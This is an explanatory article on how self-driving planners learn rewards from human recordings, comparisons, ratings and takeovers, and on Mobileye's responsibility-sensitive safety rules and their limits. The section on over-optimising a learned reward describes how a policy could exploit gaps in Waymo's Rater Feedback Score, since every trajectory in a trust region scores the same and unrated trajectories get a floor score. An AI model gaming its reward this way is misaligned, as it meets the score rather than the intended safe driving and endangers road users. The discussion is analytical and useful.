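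A reward learned from recorded driving can favor speeding without representing it as a violation. If the features include speed but not the speed limit, a driver who habitually exceeds the limit appears only as someone who values speed. A feature for exceeding the limit would make the habit visible, but its fitted weight would still reflect how often drivers speed. Sarkar and colleagues inferred reward weights for drivers at junctions. Where the weights differed significantly between speed groups, faster drivers had lower safety weights. A model in which drivers always waited for other vehicles and pedestrians predicted real drivers less accurately than the models with fitted weights did, so describing these drivers more accurately meant departing from that rule.

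Some of these habits may not be preferences. A driver may follow closely because they are distracted, misjudge the gap or are in a queue where other cars would fill any larger gap. IRL infers a preference for short gaps in all of these cases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no model of how people turn preferences into behaviour will be entirely right. For instance, most IRL methods assume that people are neutral about risk, but they often are not. In experiments they cite, wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors.

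### Filtering the recordings

Developers can learn the reward only from good driving, either by hiring careful drivers or by deleting every recording that contains a rolling stop, speeding or a short gap. This works for violations that software can detect. If every remaining recording shows a full stop, the fitted reward will favour full stops.

But a filter needs a definition of the violation, so part of the reward is now a written rule, with that rule's faults. A filter that deletes every crossing of a solid line removes the sensible crossings along with the careless ones, and leaves no example of how to pass the van. To keep the sensible crossings, someone has to judge each crossing individually.

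The driving left after filtering may also be unrepresentative. If only 15% of drivers stop at an empty junction, those who do may be unusually cautious in general, or may have seen a pedestrian that the sensors missed. A reward fitted to their driving could encourage hesitation as well as obedience. Filtering also cannot add situations missing from the recordings, and selecting careful drivers leaves even less evidence about danger because they have fewer crashes and near misses than others.

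Another option is to keep the bad recordings and label them as bad. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) treat good demonstrations as better than the policy's current behavior and failed ones as worse. The failed demonstrations provide some evidence about what the reward should discourage. However, someone still has to decide which recordings are failures, and researchers cannot ethically record enough real crashes.

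### Imitation Is Not Enough

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo (2022) measured the shortcomings of imitation learning when data are plentiful. They used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. To find the hardest scenes, they used a classifier that estimated how likely each segment was to produce a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove it again in simulation.

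The study compared four ways of training a driving policy. The first copied the recorded drivers' actions. The second, called MGAIL, also imitated the recordings but let the policy drive in simulation during training, so it could learn from the consequences of its own errors. The third used reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward, and the fourth combined that reward with copying. The reward had only two terms, a penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle and a penalty for coming within a metre of the road edge or leaving the road. The results below are for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is a segment with at least one collision or departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

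| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in simulation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Written reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Copying plus written reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. In one scene, the imitation policy hit a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while the combined policy left enough room. A trajectory that clips someone can be almost identical to one a human drove, and the researchers suggest that imitation is insensitive to small collisions because it has no explicit penalty for them.

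Over all scenes, however, imitation in simulation failed slightly less often than the combined method and made more progress. The written reward helped when examples were scarce but hurt performance somewhat when there were plenty. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without greatly increasing failures.

The simulation also limits the result. Other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so a policy that slowed down more than the original driver might be hit from behind. The researchers examined 40 failures of each policy and found that 15 of the combined policy's failures were of this kind, compared with 6 of MGAIL's. Another 7 happened because the combined policy moved into another lane, which MGAIL never did in its sample. The reward contained no traffic rules, so the policy could learn them only through imitation.

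The experiment also shows that narrowing the data can hurt imitation, which needs many examples to learn a preference that nobody has stated. When Lu and colleagues trained the copying method on only the hardest 1% of segments, its failure rate on such scenes rose from 5.79% to 7.66%.

These figures are from 2022, and networks and simulators have since improved. The underlying problem remains, and in 2026 Yang and colleagues still recommended further training after imitation. Outside driving, Brown and colleagues found in 2025 that combining demonstrations with preference labels often produced better policies than using either alone. They generated both kinds of feedback from known rewards in simulated tasks, so their labels were more consistent than real people's would be.

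## Learning a reward from comparisons, ratings and takeovers

People can judge trajectories that nobody has driven, so their judgements can fill gaps in driving recordings. To turn these judgements into a reward, engineers need an assumption about how a person's choice depends on the rewards of the available trajectories.

### From choices to a reward

Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that each trajectory has a reward R, and that the odds of a person choosing A over B are e^R(A) to e^R(B). The probability of choosing A is therefore

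P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d). This is the maximum-entropy formula for a scene with only two candidates. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%.

Engineers then look for the rewards that make the collected answers most probable. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard loss, which for one comparison is

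loss = −[y ln σ(d) + (1 − y) ln σ(−d)]

Here d is R(A) − R(B), and y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer CROSS to WAIT. The total loss is −80 ln σ(d) − 20 ln σ(−d), and its slope is 100 σ(d) − 80. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, at σ(d) = 0.8, which gives

d = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The reward function R is usually a neural network or a weighted sum of features, so once R is fitted to some trajectories, it also assigns rewards to others that nobody compared.

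The gap measures how many raters agreed, not how much they cared. If 99 of 100 raters prefer one option, the gap is ln 99, or about 4.6, whether they are choosing slightly gentler braking or choosing CROSS over SQUEEZE because of the person beside the van.

Because the gap is finite, a large enough gain elsewhere can always outweigh it. Suppose the same reward, fitted to other comparisons as well, adds 0.5 for each second saved. SQUEEZE then scores higher than CROSS if it saves more than 9.2 seconds, which could happen when CROSS has to wait for a line of oncoming cars. Unanimous raters do not solve this, because the fitted gap then depends on when training stops, as the collision weight did in maximum-entropy fitting.

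Comparisons also do not determine the reward's zero point. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the differences between them unchanged, so we cannot learn from comparisons alone whether the better of two trajectories is good enough to drive.

### Choosing the questions

Each answer takes a person's time, so the choice of pairs matters. In a 2017 driving study, Sadigh and colleagues let software choose them. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, by Katz, Maleki and colleagues, describes and extends that study. The software in the 2017 study keeps a probability for each plausible set of reward weights. After every answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance of that answer under those weights, so weights that predicted the answer well become more likely. It then searches for the pair of trajectories whose answer should narrow down the weights the most. An answer is most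 informative when the plausible weights are evenly split between the two trajectories, and it adds nothing when they all favour the same one, such as CROSS over WAIT.

The most informative questions can be absurd, such as one Katz and colleagues show in which a person must choose between a car that repeatedly hits another vehicle and a car that leaves the road and reverses. Their method produces more realistic choices by picking two sets of reward weights that are both likely but far apart and showing the best trajectory under each.

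The researchers tested it with 15 licensed drivers, who each answered 100 questions about a simulated car on a three-lane road. The reward began with four hand-written features: lane position, speed, heading and distance from the other car. When they added a fifth feature, a small neural network fitted to each driver's answers, predictions on 75 further questions improved for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The four features had evidently left out something that people cared about, which better questions alone could not have recovered. This omission may also explain why Sadigh and colleagues had found similar rewards for all their participants.

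Comparisons can also show that people do not want a car to drive as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (Basu et al., 2017) found that participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They chose the style they believed was theirs, but they actually drove more aggressively. A reward fitted to their recorded driving would therefore have been too aggressive for them as passengers.

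### Waymo's rated trajectories

Ratings on a fixed scale supply the zero point that comparisons lack. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset that uses such ratings for rare events, like debris on the road, a cyclist losing control or a vehicle cutting in. Software searches driving logs for candidates, and people then discard the ordinary ones. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, about 0.03% of the distance remained after both steps. The dataset contains 4,021 20-second segments.

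In each segment that receives ratings, a labeller finds the earliest moment when the event is visible. A prediction model proposes up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds, and software reduces these to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Raters choose three, including at least one they consider appropriate, and score each from 0 to 10. Waymo has released the ratings for 479 validation scenes and keeps those for the 1,505 test scenes hidden.

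Every trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. The deductions add up, and raters may take off more when several faults combine.

Under these instructions, the human labels partly reflect written rules. A trajectory whose only fault is breaking the law scores 8, above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for safe and feasible driving. In the van scene, WAIT would score 9 for a single inefficiency, CROSS 8 for illegality, and SQUEEZE 8 for a near miss. A rater who followed the instructions literally would prefer waiting, and would rate crossing an empty lane no higher than passing 0.3 m from a person. The same rater might answer differently if asked only which trajectory is best.

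### The Rater Feedback Score

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) extends the three ratings to any trajectory a planner proposes. Around each rated trajectory, at 3 and 5 seconds, it draws a rectangle called a trust region. A proposal inside the rectangle receives the full rating s. Outside it, the score decays:

score = s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Here m is the lengthwise error divided by the lengthwise tolerance or the sideways error divided by the sideways tolerance, whichever is larger. An error of twice the tolerance reduces a rating of 10 to 1. The formula takes the highest result over the three rated trajectories, averages the results for 3 and 5 seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

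At 11 m/s or more, the sideways tolerance is 1 m at 3 seconds and 1.8 m at 5 seconds, and the lengthwise tolerance is four times as large. Both shrink at lower speeds, to half these values below 1.4 m/s.

The tolerances accept harmless variation, but they can also hide differences that matter to raters. Suppose raters give CROSS 8 and SQUEEZE only 4, the two trajectories run 0.8 m apart, and the vehicle approaches at 8 m/s. The sideways tolerance is then 0.84 m at 3 seconds and 1.52 m at 5 seconds, so SQUEEZE lies inside the region around CROSS. Because the formula takes the highest result, SQUEEZE scores 8 despite its own rating of 4. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the rule as taking the rating of the nearest trajectory, which would avoid this error.

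### Training on the ratings

The driving model Poutine first learned from 83 hours of Japanese driving and 11 hours of rare events recorded by Waymo. Rowe and colleagues then used RFS as a reward on the 479 scenes with published ratings. The model generated eight trajectories for each scene, and training made those with above-average scores more likely. This raised its score on the hidden test scenes from 7.91 to 7.99, enough to lead Waymo's 2025 challenge.

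AutoVLA, a similar model, used its distance from the recorded drive as the reward and scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues believe that reinforcement learning helped Poutine more than AutoVLA because Poutine's reward matched the evaluation. That is plausible, since distance and RFS agreed only roughly across 19 submissions. But Poutine was already about 0.35 points above AutoVLA's final score before training on any ratings, and training on them added only 0.08. The two models also differed in their training data and in the written reasoning they learned to produce. A fair test would train the same model separately with each reward.

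By late 2026 the best published scores were slightly higher. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) left NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 model unchanged and trained a small controller to adjust how strongly the model's written reasoning influences its trajectory. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used RFS to train a scorer that ranks 64 candidates.

| System | RFS on test scenes | Use of the ratings |
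|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 7.556 | none |
| Poutine before reinforcement learning | 7.91 | none |
| Poutine | 7.99 | reward for the policy |
| GGDriver | 8.110 | training the scorer |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with controller | 8.135 | training the controller |

Ratings account for only part of this progress. When Sun and colleagues retrained an earlier planner, DrivoR, with the same kind of scorer, it reached 7.783. GGDriver did better than DrivoR because it processes the camera images differently.

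The recorded drives score only 8.13 on the validation scenes, because the real driver did not always do what raters liked best. That score is not enough to judge whether the leading systems match human drivers. Before reinforcement learning, Poutine scored 8.12 on the validation scenes but 7.91 on the test scenes, which suggests that the test scenes are harder to score well on and that the recorded drives might score lower there too. Matching their score over five seconds is also far from matching a human driver over a whole journey.

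### Learning from takeovers

A person who takes the wheel also shows that they prefer their own next action to the system's. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) turn each takeover into several preference labels. Once a second, their simulator shows the supervisor where the car will go if it continues with its current action. If the path ends in a crash, for instance, the supervisor takes over for the next second.

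The method assumes that the supervisor would also have preferred their correction at the next few points along the predicted path. With a horizon of four steps, one takeover labels the current position and four predicted ones, some of them closer to the crash. The policy then learns from two losses. One copies the supervisor's actions, and the other makes the supervisor's action more likely than the rejected one at each labelled position:

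loss = −ln σ(β ln π(a⁺) − β ln π(a⁻))

Here π(a⁺) is the probability that the policy gives to the supervisor's action, π(a⁻) is the probability that it gives to its own rejected action, and β sets how strongly a difference between the two counts.

The policy trained for 12 minutes over 10,000 steps of driving, 2,900 of them under human control. It then completed 76% of unfamiliar simulated routes. The best competing method completed 46% and needed 4,900 human steps. A policy trained to copy 20,000 steps of human driving completed none.

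The horizon needs to be long enough to include the dangerous positions ahead, but one that is too long applies the correction to positions where the supervisor would have done something else. For example, steering left now may avoid the van, but doing so two seconds later may be too late or lead into oncoming traffic. In these driving tests, success rose as the horizon increased to four and eventually fell at longer horizons.

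Cai and colleagues assume that the supervisor always knows and performs the best correction, and they tested the method only in simulation. On real roads, people take over for many reasons. The passenger behind the van may do so out of impatience, and a system that treats every takeover as a safety correction would wrongly learn that the car had been driving unsafely.

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes TrajHF, a system from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The researchers divided takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to find scenes in which driving style matters. From these scenes they built a set of 4,489 clips of driving that annotators had labelled aggressive. TrajHF rewards a planned trajectory for being close to the driving in the clip, so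 people help choose the examples but do not score the plans.

Five professional annotators compared trajectories on 199 clips without knowing which model had produced each one. They were asked which trajectory better fitted the aggressive style, not which was better driving. Counting ties, they judged the reinforcement-trained model at least as good a fit as the original in 75.2% of cases, compared with 65.3% for a model that simply copied the same clips. In one scene, the reinforcement-trained model used the opposite lane to pass people on the road whom the original model would have followed.

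TrajHF is also known for scoring 94.0 on the first version of NAVSIM. That score is weak evidence about learning from preferences, because the researchers did not use Li Auto's data to get it. They generated 100 candidates per scene and filtered them.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Suppose a developer wants a policy π that earns a high reward, minus β times a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the policy before tuning. The best such policy gives each trajectory τ a probability proportional to

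π_ref(τ) × e^(R(τ)/β)

Solving for the reward gives R(τ) = β ln[π(τ)/π_ref(τ)], plus a term that is the same for every trajectory in the scene. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. If a person prefers A to B, the loss therefore needs only the probabilities that the two policies assign:

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)])

A small β allows large changes to the policy. With β = 0.1, fitting an 80% preference for CROSS over WAIT multiplies the odds of CROSS over WAIT by 4¹⁰, about a million. A policy that began with even odds would then almost never wait, even though one rater in five preferred waiting.

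*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this loss, with the same β, to a planner that chooses among 8,192 fixed trajectories. It builds the preference pairs without human raters. The preferred trajectory is the one with the best combination of closeness to the recorded drive and NAVSIM's written score. The rejected trajectory is the one closest to the recorded drive among those with a written score below 0.3. These pairs teach the planner to distinguish safe from unsafe driving among trajectories that look human.

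DPO raised the planner's NAVSIM score from 88.8 to 90.0. Pairing the best trajectory with the worst gave 89.3, so the harder pairs helped. The researchers also tried the earlier training stage with only one source of supervision. Training on imitation alone gave 82.5. Training on the written score alone gave 87.2, but the planner drove aggressively, making more progress and causing more collisions than one trained on both.

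Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, object that strict pairs waste most of the candidates. Their method labels each trajectory separately as desirable or undesirable, again with a formula. Such work shows that preference losses are a convenient way to train a planner, but it isn't evidence of what people prefer, because the "preferences" are derived from a hand-written reward and share its omissions.

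### Raters, clips and misleading features

When 80 raters choose CROSS and 20 choose WAIT, Bradley–Terry treats the minority as noise around a single shared reward. The same split could come from 100 people who are each unsure, or from 20 people who firmly object to crossing solid lines. In either case, a planner that always takes the highest-ranked candidate will cross every time.

The answers also depend on who does the rating. Professional annotators who label driving style every day may see a scene differently from a passenger, and neither has the viewpoint of someone unloading a van in that scene. Datasets such as Reasonable Crowd use judgments from members of the public instead, but even a larger group can leave out the people most affected by the driving.

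Five seconds is a short time to judge a plan. A car that waits behind the van for five seconds loses little time, while one that waits for ten minutes blocks the street, but the first five seconds of each wait look identical. Waymo's raters also have information that the planner does not, because they can watch what other road users did next. A risky pass may look acceptable to a rater who knows that the person beside the van never stepped back. Since other road users replay their recorded movements, raters cannot see how anyone would have reacted to a different trajectory.

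A reward model can also learn to reward a feature that only happens to accompany what people approve of. If the trajectory that left more room for pedestrians was also the slower one in every comparison, a reward for slowness would explain the answers as well as a reward for distance. It would also give SQUEEZE a high score if the vehicle passed the person at walking pace. Comparisons that vary speed and distance separately would expose the mistake, but someone has to suspect it before they know to collect them.

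Raters' reasons for their choices can help train a reward model. Nayak and colleagues had people tag their choices with labels such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and trained the reward model to predict both the choices and the tags. Their test used 350 comparisons in an off-road simulation without traffic. Adding the learned reward to a hand-written one raised the share of successful runs from 67.5% to 77.5%.

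### Over-optimising a learned reward

All these errors grow more harmful as a policy trains harder on the reward. The clearest measurements of this still come from language models and simulated robots, including the one that left the drawer shut. In driving, RFS has gaps that a policy could exploit. Every trajectory within a trust region earns the same score, so training on RFS gives a policy no reason to keep the extra 0.8 m that CROSS leaves between the vehicle and the person. A harmless trajectory that no rater considered can also get the floor score of 4, the same as one that hits somebody.

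The problem is worse when there are few labels. Seo and Joa report that fine-tuning Alpamayo's trajectory generator with the rater score as its reward lowered its average score on 358 held-out scenes from 8.236 to 8.191. They had only 120 rated scenes for training. The drop is small and probably due more to overfitting than to a loophole in the reward. In a similar test, Poutine trained on 416 rated scenes and improved on the 63 held-out scenes.

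The usual protection is to keep the policy close to human driving. DriveDPO and TrajHF both retain a loss that keeps the tuned policy near earlier behaviour, and the takeover method depends on a similar copying loss. When Cai and colleagues tested that method with a trained network in place of the human supervisor, removing the copying loss cut success from 81% to 4%, and removing the preference loss cut it to 42%. Preferences can therefore correct a policy that already drives roughly like a human, but on their own they are a poor basis for learning to drive.

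Keeping the policy close to human driving limits how far it can exploit an error in the learned reward, but the error remains, and the policy also keeps human habits. Developers who want a firm limit can use the learned reward only to choose among trajectories that pass fixed rules.

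## Responsibility-sensitive safety

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a set of fixed, hand-written driving rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS sets a minimum distance from other road users and prescribes what a vehicle must do once it is closer than that. Unlike a reward, it does not rank trajectories.

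The researchers wanted an alternative to demonstrating safety by test driving. They put the fatal accident rate of human drivers in the United States at about one per million hours. Showing that an automated vehicle is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. They turned instead to the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and expressed it as five rules:

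1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if someone fails to give it.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

Most of the paper turns these rules into distances and required reactions.

### Deriving the safe distance

The best-known formula comes from the first rule. A rear car follows a front car in the same lane, and the front car brakes to a stop. The formula needs these quantities:

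- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the response time, from the moment the front car brakes until the rear car does.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_r is the least braking the rear car will apply once it responds.
- b_f is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

In the worst case, the rear car is still accelerating when the front car brakes. During the response time it travels

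v_r ρ + ½ a ρ²

and its speed rises to v_r + aρ. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs v²/2b to stop, so the rear car then travels a further

(v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r

Meanwhile the front car travels v_f²/2b_f before it stops, which gives the rear car that much extra room. The safe distance is therefore

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

or zero if the result is negative. It is enough to compare the two stopping points because the formula assumes that b_f is larger than b_r. Once the cars have the same speed, the front car slows faster, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

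Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The first row of the table gives the result, and the other rows each change one value.

| Parameters | Response | Rear car brakes | Front car brakes | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10.4 m | 57.8 m | −25 m | 43 m |
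| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 10.4 m | 38.5 m | −25 m | 24 m |
| Response takes 1 s | 21.5 m | 66.1 m | −25 m | 63 m |

The cars travel at the same speed in all three rows, but the required gap ranges from 1.2 to 3.1 seconds. The parameters determine how cautious the car is and affect how much traffic a road can carry. If every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the safe distance, one lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour in the first row, 2,500 in the second and 1,100 in the third.

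Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a high b_f covers nearly every car the vehicle might follow but makes the driving very defensive. If b_f is infinite, the last term disappears and the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would require a distance of 68 m in the example. The researchers argue that regulation should set the parameters, because these determine what each driver may assume about the others.

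### Danger and the proper response

Two cars driving side by side in neighbouring lanes have no lengthwise gap, but they are not in danger as long as both keep to their lanes. A situation therefore counts as dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short.

The sideways formula assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake until neither is moving sideways. At that point they must still be at least μ apart, a small margin that allows for the way cars wander within a lane. If the cars approach each other sideways at speeds u₁ and u₂, the safe distance is

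d = μ + s(u₁) + s(u₂), with s(u) = uρ + ½ a ρ² + (u + aρ)² / 2b

where a and b are now sideways acceleration and braking. With invented values of 0.2 m/s² for a, 0.8 m/s² for b, 0.5 s for ρ and 0.1 m for μ, two cars that hold their lanes need 0.16 m between them. If one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 0.63 m.

The required reaction, called the proper response, depends on which of the two distances became too short last. If one car was following another, the rear car must brake at b_r or harder after the response time, until the distance is safe again. If it stops first, it must not start moving again while the situation is still dangerous. The front car must brake no harder than b_f. If the cars were side by side, each must stop moving towards the other, so a car that is holding its lane already complies.

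The paper's example gives a safe distance of half a metre for a pedestrian standing on a residential street. This is how far the pedestrian would move if they accelerated at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slowed to a stop at the same rate. In the van scene, SQUEEZE breaks the rule by passing the person at 0.3 m, while CROSS complies by passing at 1.1 m.

CROSS also has to keep a safe distance from oncoming traffic. When two cars drive towards each other, this distance is the sum of their stopping distances, and the car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder than the other. Suppose the automated vehicle pulls out at 8 m/s and a car appears 90 m ahead at 14 m/s. If the automated vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and the other car at 3 m/s², and the remaining values stay as before, the safe distance is about 63 m. The gap shrinks to that after 1.2 seconds. Unless there is room to pass side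 by side, both cars must then brake to a stop, with the automated vehicle still over the line. RSS prevents the collision but doesn't keep the vehicle from getting stuck there, so the planner has to predict this outcome before pulling out.

### Why no collision follows if everyone complies

The proof uses induction to show that the first stage of a drive is safe and that every safe stage leads to another. A stationary car may set off only when the situation is safe. No collision can happen while the situation remains safe, because two cars must become too close before they can touch. When the distance first becomes too short, there is still exactly enough room for the proper response, which keeps the cars apart until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. A new safe stage then begins.

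This reasoning considers cars two at a time. The vehicle's acceleration is limited separately for each neighbouring car, and the strictest limit applies. The limits never conflict, because no proper response requires a car to speed up. If a car had to accelerate whenever another approached quickly from behind, that requirement could conflict with the need to brake for a car ahead.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add definitions for junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and conclude that no collisions can occur if all road users comply. In simple following, a car that responds properly will not hit the car in front, even if other road users do not comply, provided the front car brakes no harder than b_f and does not reverse.

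In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) gives the full proof for the following car and stresses that each kind of scene needs its own rule and proof. A complete set of rules and proofs would take enormous effort. The rules also cover only safety, so a proper response can be harsh on passengers.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the vehicle perceives other road users correctly. In the first example, overestimating the front car's speed by 2 m/s would make the calculated distance about 5 m too short. The 2017 paper deals with sensing errors separately by requiring at least two independent systems to detect each object.

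The proof also assumes that both cars brake as expected. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 5 m sooner, and in the worst case a rear car that left a gap of exactly 43 m hits it. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) used funding from Mobileye's parent company, Intel, to examine how often such assumptions might fail. They point out that the rear car cannot detect whether the front car's owner has fitted stronger brakes or better tyres. The rear car may also brake worse than expected if its brakes are hot or wet or its tyres are worn.

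How hard a car can brake also depends on the road. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a car can brake at about 2 m/s² on level ground but only about 1 m/s² on a one-in-ten downhill slope. Curves also reduce braking, because the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car. If the road allows a total acceleration of 4 m/s² and the curve requires 3 m/s², only about 2.6 m/s² is left for braking.

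Slippery roads are most dangerous when the two cars have different grip. If snow limited both cars to accelerating and braking at 2 m/s², a 21 m gap would be enough at 20 m/s with a 0.5 s response time. But Koopman and colleagues describe a front car braking on a cleared tyre track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car at only 2 m/s², the safe distance rises to 96 m.

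The full range of safe distances was calculated for two cars at 25 m/s with a response time of 0.5 s. For each range of braking, the calculation used the least safe value. Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s².

| Rear car's braking | Front car's hardest braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g or more | up to 0.3 g | 1.4 m |
| 0.6–1.0 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 100 m |
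| 0.05–0.1 g | 1 g or more | 727 m |

A vehicle that always allowed for the worst case would keep more than 700 m behind the car in front, even on a dry summer day. Other drivers would hardly tolerate that and would keep moving into the gap. With a smaller fixed distance, the safety guarantee no longer holds on ice. This is a serious objection to using a single set of parameters for all conditions, although it does not invalidate the proof.

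Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula does not cover. If the rear car has much better brakes than the front car, the two can collide while both are still braking, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. If the rear car in the first example instead brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the original formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the cars need about 2.4 m. The 2017 proof excludes this case by assuming that the front car brakes harder, but a real car will sometimes follow one with worse brakes. Koopman and colleagues added a second calculation to cover this case.

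Some events fall outside any reasonable parameters. A boulder might fall in front of the lead car and stop it almost instantly, or the car might slide backwards down an icy hill.

### What RSS leaves out

RSS covers little of traffic law. It does include right of way, and a green light gives one route priority over another, but a car with a green light must still brake for one that is stuck in the junction. RSS counts a situation as dangerous only if there is another road user to collide with, so it does not forbid running a red light at an empty junction. The safe distance grows with speed, but RSS sets no general speed limit. Hasuo notes that the rules also ignore turn signals, even though a signal changes what other drivers should expect.

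RSS has no rule about solid lines either. In the van scene with no oncoming traffic, it rules out SQUEEZE and lets the planner choose between WAIT and CROSS. A developer could turn RSS into a score by measuring how far the actual distance exceeds the safe one, as Hasuo describes. Such a score would favour the trajectory that stays furthest from everyone, which people would not necessarily prefer.

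### Blamelessness and safety

In RSS, a road user who fails to make the proper response is responsible for the resulting collision. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 paper's criticism that the rules keep an automated vehicle from causing accidents but do less to avoid accidents altogether.

An example in the 2017 paper supports the criticism. A pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light, and the automated vehicle has a green one. The vehicle may drive at normal speed without allowing for the pedestrian, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. A careful driver might slow down a little, particularly if the pedestrian were a child. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², a car needs 23 m to stop from 14 m/s but 13 m from 10 m/s.

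Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no vehicle can be guaranteed to avoid every accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway is surrounded by others and may have nowhere to go if one steers into it, a risk it can rule out only by staying parked.

Their fifth rule answers the criticism better. If another road user fails to respond properly, the vehicle must brake or swerve to avoid the collision whenever it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. But this duty begins only once the situation is dangerous, so it does not require the vehicle to slow down beforehand for the pedestrian at the red light. That part of the criticism remains valid, and a developer who wants more caution has to add it through the parameters or the reward.

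There are also collisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the car behind has no room to swerve and hits it. The rear car was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. The swerving car broke that rule but was not in the collision. The 2017 paper accepts such cases because normal driving depends on this assumption. Without it, a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² would always have to stay at least 45 m behind the next one, which is more than motorway drivers commonly leave.

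George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) object in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* that RSS does not explicitly consider causation, which matters for legal responsibility. Their own measure captures how much one road user reduces the collision-free actions available to another, compared with what would be available if the first had behaved as expected. A score of 1 means that the first left the other no way to avoid a collision. Someone still has to define the expected behaviour, and the researchers suggest RSS as one source, so their measure could add to RSS instead of replacing it.

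### Calibrating the parameters

One way to choose the parameters is to study how people drive. Hasuo quotes an example set from a 2020 study by Xu, Wang and Wu, who calibrated the parameters using recordings of everyday driving. The set has a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 and 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, these values give a safe distance of 34 m, or 1.7 seconds of travel. This is 9 m less than in the first example, mainly because the response time is shorter.

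Calibration studies have not produced one set of parameter values that works everywhere. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites three such studies from 2020 and 2021 as indicating that values matching average human driving may lead to driving that is too aggressive in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones. Like rewards learned from recordings, calibrated parameters can also reproduce drivers' habit of following too closely.

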